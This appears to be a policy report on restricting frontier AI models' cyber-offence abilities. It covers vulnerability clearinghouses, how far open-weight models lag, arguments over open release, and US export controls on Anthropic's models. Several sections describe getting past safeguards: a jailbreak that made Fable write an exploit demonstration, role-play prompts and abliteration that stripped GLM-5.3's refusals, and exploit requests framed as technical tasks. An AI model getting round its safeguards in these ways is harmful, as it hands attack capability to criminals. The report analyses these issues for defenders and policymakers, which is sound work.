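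Under a newer approach, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends unchecked findings straight to projects that ask for them, without going through the outside firms. Testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version. Anthropic said 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or duplicates, and one was wrong. An engineer at OpenSSL, whose code encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Help Net Security that a report with a working exploit is quick to verify. Anthropic recounts that a Mozilla researcher had earlier asked it to send in bulk all the Firefox crashes it had found, without waiting for validation.

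These are fairly well-staffed projects, and Anthropic recommends the scanner only to teams that already keep up with their serious reports. Overwhelmed teams need something else, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

### Gold Eagle

The US government opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws, in mid-July 2026 under a June executive order. The Treasury Department runs it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Taking part is voluntary.

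Suppose a bank's AI model finds a flaw in a program that many other banks use. The bank can report it through VINCE, a platform run by a research institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Software removes duplicate reports and ranks the rest, and the most important ones go to analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center, who have handled coordinated disclosure for decades. Engineers from government and industry then help check and fix the flaw. An official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, would also stop organisations from duplicating scans for the same flaws. Gold Eagle will also look for flaws itself, using models including Mythos.

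Several experts told Cybersecurity Dive a month later that the scheme was too small for its task. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the coordination centre had too few analysts for a programme this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also doubted that Gold Eagle could organise scanning, because researchers around the world will scan what they like. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, said the government should rebuild CISA, which had this job until the administration cut its staff and froze many of its partnerships. Treasury lacks the expertise and the long relationships with researchers, although large banks were among the first to use Mythos.

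The more serious objection is that a single store of unpatched flaws is an obvious target. An attacker who broke into VINCE could get flaws that would otherwise take break-ins at hundreds of companies and projects to collect. Officials responded in July that they were building a way to distribute the flaws without leaks, but they hadn't finished it and Gold Eagle was already accepting reports.

Gold Eagle's supporters make a stronger case that it would be useful. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can tell a power company which of 50 patches to install first, or how to protect a machine that it can't patch. Even Moussouris thought a clearinghouse that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well". Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, expects people to use Gold Eagle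 only for flaws that need national coordination. If he is right, most flaws will never enter the system, which would ease the staffing problem and leave less to steal. Gold Eagle would then be useful, but much smaller than the White House has described.

The effort also had a legal problem because it relies on a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information that was due to expire in September 2026. The official who spoke to reporters said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress didn't renew the law.

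### Akrites

The Linux Foundation started a private alternative, Akrites, about three weeks before Gold Eagle. It describes Akrites as a single place to coordinate repairs to important open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). The founding members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and several security companies, provide engineers and money. A shared response team checks flaws and works on fixes with each project's maintainers, so a maintainer who might have received five conflicting emails gets one confirmed report and a tested patch.

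Akrites covers only open-source software, a narrower scope than Gold Eagle's, but it puts more effort into the part of the work that is short of people. It also takes responsibility for the last step, getting patches installed. SecurityWeek quotes the foundation's promise to judge itself by how many patches people install, not how many it publishes.

If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will maintain it. This alarmed at least one participant on a security mailing list, who wrote that the foundation would copy people's projects, declare itself the new maintainer and fix the code without them. Yves-Alexis (2026) asked where the foundation had said so, and another participant pointed out that the rule applies only to abandoned packages. The critic's anger makes more sense as a complaint about money, since the critic also asked why companies hadn't paid volunteer maintainers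 during the previous 20 years.

Akrites also creates a risk by pooling information about flaws. Its response team will hold details of unfixed flaws in software that banks and hospitals use, and some of its members sell security products. A member that learned of a flaw a month early could protect its own customers first and advertise that it had done so. The foundation promises confidentiality, which will have to protect against misuse by members as well as outsiders.

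### When the recipient also attacks

A security company that hoards a flaw might gain some customers, but a government can use the flaw to spy. The White House (2026) lists the Department of War, its name for the Pentagon, among Gold Eagle's partners. The Pentagon includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and also helps protect American ones. If somebody reports a flaw in a router that both American hospitals and a foreign army use, the NSA has reasons both to want it fixed and to want it left alone for a while.

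The United States handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the government published in 2017. An agency that learns of a newly discovered flaw that isn't publicly known notifies the NSA, which acts as secretary. Other agencies then declare any interest in it, and a board with members from about ten departments decides whether to tell the software's maker. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying, policing or war against how many people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review the decision each year.

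The process has gaps. An agency's agreement with whoever supplied a flaw may keep that flaw from reaching the board. The public also learns little about the results, since the government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year but not how many it kept secret. A board that handles flaws individually would struggle with the thousands that AI models now find. The White House did not say in its launch statement whether reports to Gold Eagle go through the process, or whether Pentagon staff may use a reported flaw before its patch comes out. A rule against such use would remove much of the suspicion.

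Keeping flaws secret has caused harm before. The NSA knew of a flaw in Windows for years and told Microsoft only after losing control of its attack tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the exploit and disrupted hospitals across England.

The case for secrecy also depends on nobody else finding the flaw. That was easier to believe when finding one took an expert several months. If five people with similar models can report the same bug in a week, a rival service can probably find it too, so keeping it secret is riskier and less useful.

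China gives companies less discretion. A 2021 rule requires them to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days, so the ministry usually learns of it well before a patch exists. Later that year, an Alibaba engineer found a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in many programs, and reported it to the maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had been slow to tell the government. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to China-based hackers' growing use of zero-days, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

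An American researcher has no similar general duty and is free to tell only the software's maker. This important difference shrinks if AI companies choose to take their most dangerous discoveries to the government first.

### The cryptography disclosure

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet users rely on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics behind those methods, so there is no single maintainer to tell and no patch to write. Everyone who relies on the affected methods has to replace them, which takes large organisations years.

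The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Some other companies also heard early. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes Cloudflare's head, Matthew Prince, who wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and couldn't give details. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, and urged organisations to move to post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic published their account of the discoveries afterwards.

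The two companies did not name the algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards. They say they look for weaknesses early to give defenders time to act, and publishing a method would reduce that time. Anthropic had been far more open in July, when it published two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other was on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected any system in real use, so there was little reason to hide them.

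Secrecy seems right for the methods but is harder to defend for everything else, because an IT manager who doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't tell which systems to replace first. The NSA's advice to replace them all with the new standards partly solves this, but it is a heavy burden for anyone who can't replace everything at once. Secrecy also can't protect messages that spies have already copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later.

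The companies had few good alternatives to telling the government, which sets the standards and can make its own agencies act. But the agency that issued the warning is also tasked with reading other countries' encrypted messages. Because the companies are keeping the discovery dates secret, outsiders can't work out how long the government knew about the weaknesses before it told everyone else to prepare.

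## How long can restriction work, and would open release protect people better?

Restriction gives defenders a head start only until attackers can get an equally good model, most likely a downloadable, open-weight one. The length of that head start therefore depends mostly on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones.

### How far behind are the downloadable models?

In early July 2026 the gap looked wide. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had just tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The tests included ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It scores for each of 16 abilities it gains, from crashing the program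 to running arbitrary code. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%.

To turn scores into an estimate of how much time defenders have, AISI matched each open-weight model with the older closed model (one whose parameters stay private) it most resembled. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed like models released four months before it on short tasks, and like one released almost seven months before it in simulated networks. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Anthropic's forecast was a little longer, with many other companies expected to develop Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, SC Media reports.

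AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3, the next open-weight model, repeated only part of that jump. Launched by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 16 July, it beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench by 32% to 24% and finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 could not use any of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice, while the leading models did so with 20 of them on average.

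Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came much closer a month later. Anthropic's analysis of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concluded that attackers could now get abilities like those of Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference that small could be chance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that in another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may benefit if its rival looks dangerous, but Z.ai's own ExploitBench tests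 also show a big jump, from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 is weaker at long attacks. Irregular gave it 13 scenarios in simulated networks, each with several interdependent stages. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. Irregular had seen closed models begin to make similar progress in December 2025, with GPT-5.2.

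| Skill | Closed model | Open-weight model with similar results | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 5 to 6 months |
| Complete exploits for known V8 flaws | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 4 to 5 months |
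| Long attacks in several stages | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) or a later model | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Up to 8 months |

Project Glasswing therefore gave its first members a head start of about five months in building exploits. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that many launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so their head start was slightly longer. The 150 organisations that joined in June had about three months. Individual researchers could first apply for a Mythos model in October, when GLM-5.3 was already free to download. They still gained something, because Anthropic had stronger Mythos models by then.

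The lag runs from each new model's release. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, the public would get an equally capable model between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects such a model in 2027. The estimate could easily be wrong because it is based on a handful of models from three Chinese companies.

### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

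The restricted models have a much smaller lead in finding flaws, and may have none. The security company Semgrep had models look for a common mistake in which a website fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best Claude model tested scored 37%. The score combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw found, roughly an eighth as much as the leading models. Semgrep cautioned that this was one run on one dataset and one type of flaw.

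Z.ai's tests of GLM-5.3 show the same split. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model narrowly beat Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, by 84.5% to 83.8%, but trailed it on ExploitBench, by 54.4% to 78.0%. The CyberGym result is weak evidence about discovery, because the model gets a description of a known flaw and only has to make the program crash. Epoch AI also suspects that the leading models are close to the highest score the test allows. But according to KrASIA, Z.ai has acknowledged that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation.

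Remembering code from training makes these models look better at finding flaws than they are. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source programs and asking the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model remembered from training contributed to the answer. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was in the program from the start.

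Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because it could turn flaws into complete attacks, the ability that worried the company most, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Soon after Anthropic announced the model, Stanislav Fort, co-founder of the AI bug-hunting company AISLE, described finding one of its showcase bugs, in the FreeBSD operating system, with several smaller and older models. Hindustan Times' *How AI hackers will shake up cyber-security* reports his view that no model has a clear edge. If he is right, Anthropic was restricting a skill that attackers already had. Anthropic's concern about complete attacks is a partial answer to this argument.

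Small models' results depend heavily on how much help they get. Explaining what is wrong with a passage already known to be faulty is far easier than searching an operating system for bugs. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them seriously flawed, and a small model recognises nine of the ten but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound functions. The model looks excellent if it is shown only the ten flawed functions. But when it is run on the whole program, it produces nine correct warnings and about 500 false ones, and somebody has to check them all. A model that can build a working exploit can do much of that checking itself, so finding bugs and exploiting them are harder to separate than the benchmarks suggest.

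The objection is much weaker if ordinary software can provide the help. Semgrep wrote a program that lists the places where a website accepts requests and directs the model to each one. With it, GPT-5.5 scored 61% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53%, far above any model working alone. Nobody had to know where the flaws were. AISLE also has better evidence than the FreeBSD test. Its models found a dozen flaws that OpenSSL fixed in January, months before Mythos Preview came out. I think these results are good evidence that restriction does little to keep attackers from finding flaws.

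### How the gap closes

Competitors can build the ability themselves, and may not need to start from scratch. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 more training, without a new base model or a change of design. The training rewarded the model for completing tasks in simulated workspaces, including finding security flaws, and a separate AI grader checked the results. The model became better at building exploits than Z.ai had planned, and the ExploitBench score more than doubled in about two months. Anthropic hadn't specifically trained Mythos Preview for its hacking ability. Any company that makes a model much better at programming may therefore also make it better at hacking, whatever Anthropic and OpenAI do with their own models.

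A government could do the same in secret. Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta and has since co-founded a security company, told ChinaTalk that he expects states to further train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons. Public tests would not show how good those versions are.

Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a strong model's answers. Restricting access leaves developers fewer answers about exploits to collect. It does less to limit answers to ordinary programming questions, which the public versions of these models still provide, and training on those answers may also improve a model's hacking ability.

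Theft of the model's parameters would close the gap fastest. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview could use the model only while Anthropic's computers processed its requests. Someone who copied the parameters could run the model indefinitely, and Anthropic could not switch that copy off.

Attackers can also get more out of weaker models. Semgrep's Drew Dennison told SC Media that a cheap model run ten times can beat an expensive one run once, and he recommends using several models together. Low prices make repeated runs practical. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most benchmarks test one model at a time, so they probably understate what a patient attacker can do with a few free models.

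### The case for wide release

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restriction makes people less safe. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software, so they can check it with AI before anyone else sees it. They have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation without it. Saxe thinks the outcome depends on who adopts the technology fastest, and that restriction slows down defenders, who have the advantage.

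He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on a service where a dedicated team can watch and block them when they could download a model and remove its safeguards. If he is right, the rules mostly restrict people who follow them. For example, when the classifiers on Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, detect cyber work, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Anthropic. After GLM-5.3 was released, a defender using Fable 5 for cyber work probably had a weaker tool for building exploits than an attacker who downloaded GLM-5.3 for free.

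Saxe concludes from this that companies should offer their best cyber abilities widely, through services they monitor for abuse. He argues for open weights on different grounds, accepting that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers better tools to use unobserved. He thinks it is more dangerous for democracies to run their servers on Chinese models, as he expects they will if American companies stop releasing open-weight models.

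The record since then supports him only partly. The criminals who used ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models with few guardrails. But the state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 was using Claude Code, and Anthropic could stop it because the service was monitored. Saxe also wrote on 1 July that the crisis restrictionists predicted had not arrived, but that was before GLM-5.3 and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September.

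His point about skilled attackers also leaves out unskilled ones. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit for $20.40, after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. That adds little to what an elite team can already do, but it could give a working exploit to criminals who could never have written one.

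### The case for restriction

Defenders can outnumber attackers and still be slower, because repairs take time. Giving everyone the model in April would have let more people look for flaws, but it would not have given open-source maintainers more time to fix them. Some products, including many home routers and smart televisions, have nobody to write patches.

Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, who think access controls can only be temporary, argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that operators of critical infrastructure would be among the last to benefit from a general release. These operators are short of staff, and their systems are fragile and have to keep running while someone tests and installs each fix.

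These reasons for delay apply to any wide release. The objection to open weights is stronger, because nobody can reverse the decision. A company that opens a monitored service too early can tighten its filters, ban accounts or withdraw the model. AISI notes that once the weights are public, people can copy them, remove the safeguards and run them where nobody can monitor their use.

Built-in safeguards then offer little protection, as GLM-5.3 shows. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques, such as telling the model to play a role. They also altered the weights directly, a method called abliteration, after which the model refused only 6% of harmful requests. Some attackers would need to do even less. CAISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to build an exploit when the request was framed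 as a technical task.

Open weights also help defenders. A company can examine its unfixed flaws on its own computers without sending them to an AI provider, and no provider can refuse the work or withdraw the model halfway through. Hugging Face needed this after its break-in. But running a model as large as GLM-5.3 takes expensive hardware, so a volunteer maintainer would usually have to rent it and lose some of that privacy.

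Z.ai tried a compromise by giving selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 about two weeks before the planned release of the weights. Two weeks is long enough to test a model but very short for repairing flaws. In the earlier example, where users take four weeks to install a patch, no flaws would have been closed before the release.

### Which facts would decide between them?

GLM-5.3 has created a natural experiment. If free access to exploits at the level of Mythos Preview is as dangerous as Anthropic feared, attacks that depend on newly built exploits should rise in the months after August 2026. If they don't, restriction at that level was probably protecting people less than it seemed. The NCSC reports a rise in attacks that fits the timing, but those attacks mostly used already known weaknesses, so the rise doesn't settle the question.

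It would also help to know what newly admitted defenders do with access. If suppliers of hospital software fix serious flaws within weeks of getting a strong model, each month of waiting leaves fixable flaws in place, and Saxe's case is strong. If the reports go unread, lack of access was not the suppliers' main problem.

The case for monitored services depends on how often monitoring stops an attack before it does damage. AI companies publish the cases they catch, but that is little guide to how many they miss. Saxe told ChinaTalk that no American government body tracks how attackers use AI. He wants a new organisation to estimate this from indirect evidence, since ransomware gangs don't publish their methods.

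On present evidence, a short restriction on the newest models seems justified, because they have a real lead in building exploits and large software makers have used it. Denying ordinary defenders capabilities that a free model already offers is much harder to justify. Likewise, an American open-weight model no better than GLM-5.3 would add fairly little to what attackers have, unless it were much cheaper to run. One as good as GPT-6 Astra would end the current head start for everybody.

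### What to do when restriction no longer holds

A framework could state in advance what would end each restriction. When independent testers find that a downloadable model matches a restricted one at building exploits, the company would give any defender with a verified account access to that level of ability, keep monitoring its use, and reserve strict vetting for newer models. Testers can sometimes publish their findings shortly before a model can be downloaded. AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights.

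The test should cover models as attackers would use them, with safeguards removed and good supporting software. It should also assess each skill separately. GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos Preview on V8 exploits but still fails most of Irregular's long scenarios, so a company could allow exploit development on a user's own software while still restricting automated attacks on whole networks.

After that, more of the effort has to go into making attacks fail. Ji and Lohn want the government to measure how exposed important systems are, test how they perform under attack and shorten their recovery time. Saxe, who opposes restriction from the start, has a similar list of things to fix: administration pages open to the internet, logins without a second proof of identity, old software with known flaws, and networks where one stolen account reaches everything. None of this work requires a restricted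 model, and much of it would also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

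## What control has the United States government taken?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decide who may use the models in their access programmes. In June 2026 the US government took part in that decision twice. In an executive order on 2 June, it invited companies to show it their strongest models early. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to two models, and the company withdrew them from everyone.

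| Date (2026) | Act | What it governs | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Early government access to new models, and the choice of first users | Yes |
| 12 June | Commerce Department letter to Anthropic (controls lifted on 30 June) | Foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | No |
| August | Unpublished framework that carries out the order | The details of early access | Yes |
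| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | The companies' own safety checks | Yes |

### What Executive Order 14409 says

An executive order instructs federal agencies but can't by itself make a company do something no law requires. President Trump had planned to sign this one in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed version allows up to 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

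Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), a company finishing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced cyber capabilities. The answer depends on classified tests that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop together. The NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House), CISA and others.

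If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules meant to protect the company's secrets. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who will use the model before its public release. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so a company running something like Project Glasswing would make its first defenders wait.

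The earlier example of a product with 1,000 flaws shows roughly how waiting for a review reduces the number of flaws defenders close. With a 26-week head start, they closed 880. If attackers still catch up on the same date, a 14-day review lowers that to 800, a 30-day review to about 710, and the 90-day review in the May draft to about 365. The reduction is smaller if a later release also slows attackers down, for example because they learn from the released model's answers. The government could also spend the 30 days repairing its own systems.

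The order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The companies' programmes tend to miss these defenders. The order also created the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, and tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order doesn't specify what makes a partner trusted, or who has the final say when the company and the government disagree about one. It sets no deadline for the NSA's decision. It gives testers no power to stop a release, even if they find something alarming on day 29. It mentions limits on how the government may use a model during the review but doesn't list them, so it's unclear whether the NSA could use the model for its own spying. A company or defender can't go to court over the order, because it states that it creates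 no enforceable rights.

The order states that its section on frontier models authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", which was important to an administration that had promised not to burden the industry. But this statement applies only to that section, and the order left the government's powers under other laws unchanged. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those laws to require a licence.

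### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

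Their report reached the government. Officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent the order when that failed, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Anthropic says nobody told it why officials wanted a pause.

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Bloomberg saw a copy. Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any foreign national, anywhere, use either model, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, as News Times (2026) reports. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

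Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. Export rules normally list the goods and technology that need a licence, but the Commerce Department can use such a letter to add a licence requirement for a single company by informing it directly. US rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter could apply to people in Anthropic's own offices.

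The letter relied on a 2018 law and a regulation, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

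Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought the department was using both in new ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from the model's parameters or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had also advised companies that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none. The department also used a regulation about particular countries as the basis for a rule about every foreigner.

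An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. In a separate letter of 18 June, members of the House wrote that the action raised important questions for American competitiveness and future AI models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The legal questions still matter now that the controls are gone, because if the department's reading of the law is right, it could send a similar letter to any company that offers powerful security tools online.

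### Was the bypass dangerous?

Lutnick's letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It had received only verbal evidence. As far as it could tell, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic argued that recalling everyone's models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases.

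Anthropic's later tests support its view of this jailbreak. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Amazon or the government could check it because the other models were already available.

There was still a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable is the same model as Mythos with more safeguards, so officials who had just seen one bypass might have feared a wider one. Anthropic had warned at launch that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a broad range of attacks. Officials could not know within three days of the release how far the Amazon technique went. That could justify a short pause while government testers found out, but it doesn't justify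 leaving Anthropic to guess what it had to fix.

Over the weekend, Alex Stamos organised an open letter of protest to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Katie Moussouris, the internet pioneer Paul Vixie and the head of the security company Sophos signed it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening, and two days later Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reported more than 100. The signers argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders should assume their adversaries already had frontier models or something close.

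He was right about the bug-finding in Amazon's report, since Kimi K2.7 could do it too. What he said wasn't true of building exploits until about two months later, when the downloadable GLM-5.3 came out in August.

### How the dispute ended

Talks on 15 June produced no agreement. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable remained under the controls.

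Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model. It had the name of every organisation on the Mythos list, but it couldn't vet the hundreds of millions of people Anthropic had offered Fable to. In effect, the government was now running its own version of restricted access.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said the government had asked for it. It agreed without a letter like Anthropic's, but the events of the previous two weeks had given any company good reason to agree. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July.

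Lutnick lifted the controls on both of Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that in his letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. By its own account, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff, computing power and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

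Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Fable became more restrictive for users because of a technique that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing new.

The government gained more from the promises, because they cover models that don't exist yet. The executive order had made early access voluntary, and by the end of the month one company had promised it in order to get its products back. Lutnick described a much broader aim than fixing a jailbreak when he wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

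The episode also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion.

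In *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Chatham House called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut safety and governance around the world. The volatility also did harm in the United States, because security teams can't plan repairs around a model that may suddenly become unavailable.

### The framework that nobody has published

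The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House wouldn't say what was in it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went through it with companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

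Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions. Testing a nearly finished model lets the government check the safeguards customers will encounter, but it leaves little time to change the model if the tests go badly.

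The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is its largest gap, because nobody can reverse an open-weight release, while the releases that the government does review are the easiest to reverse. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Including American ones wouldn't close the gap completely, because the downloadable models with the strongest cyber skills have come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to volunteer.

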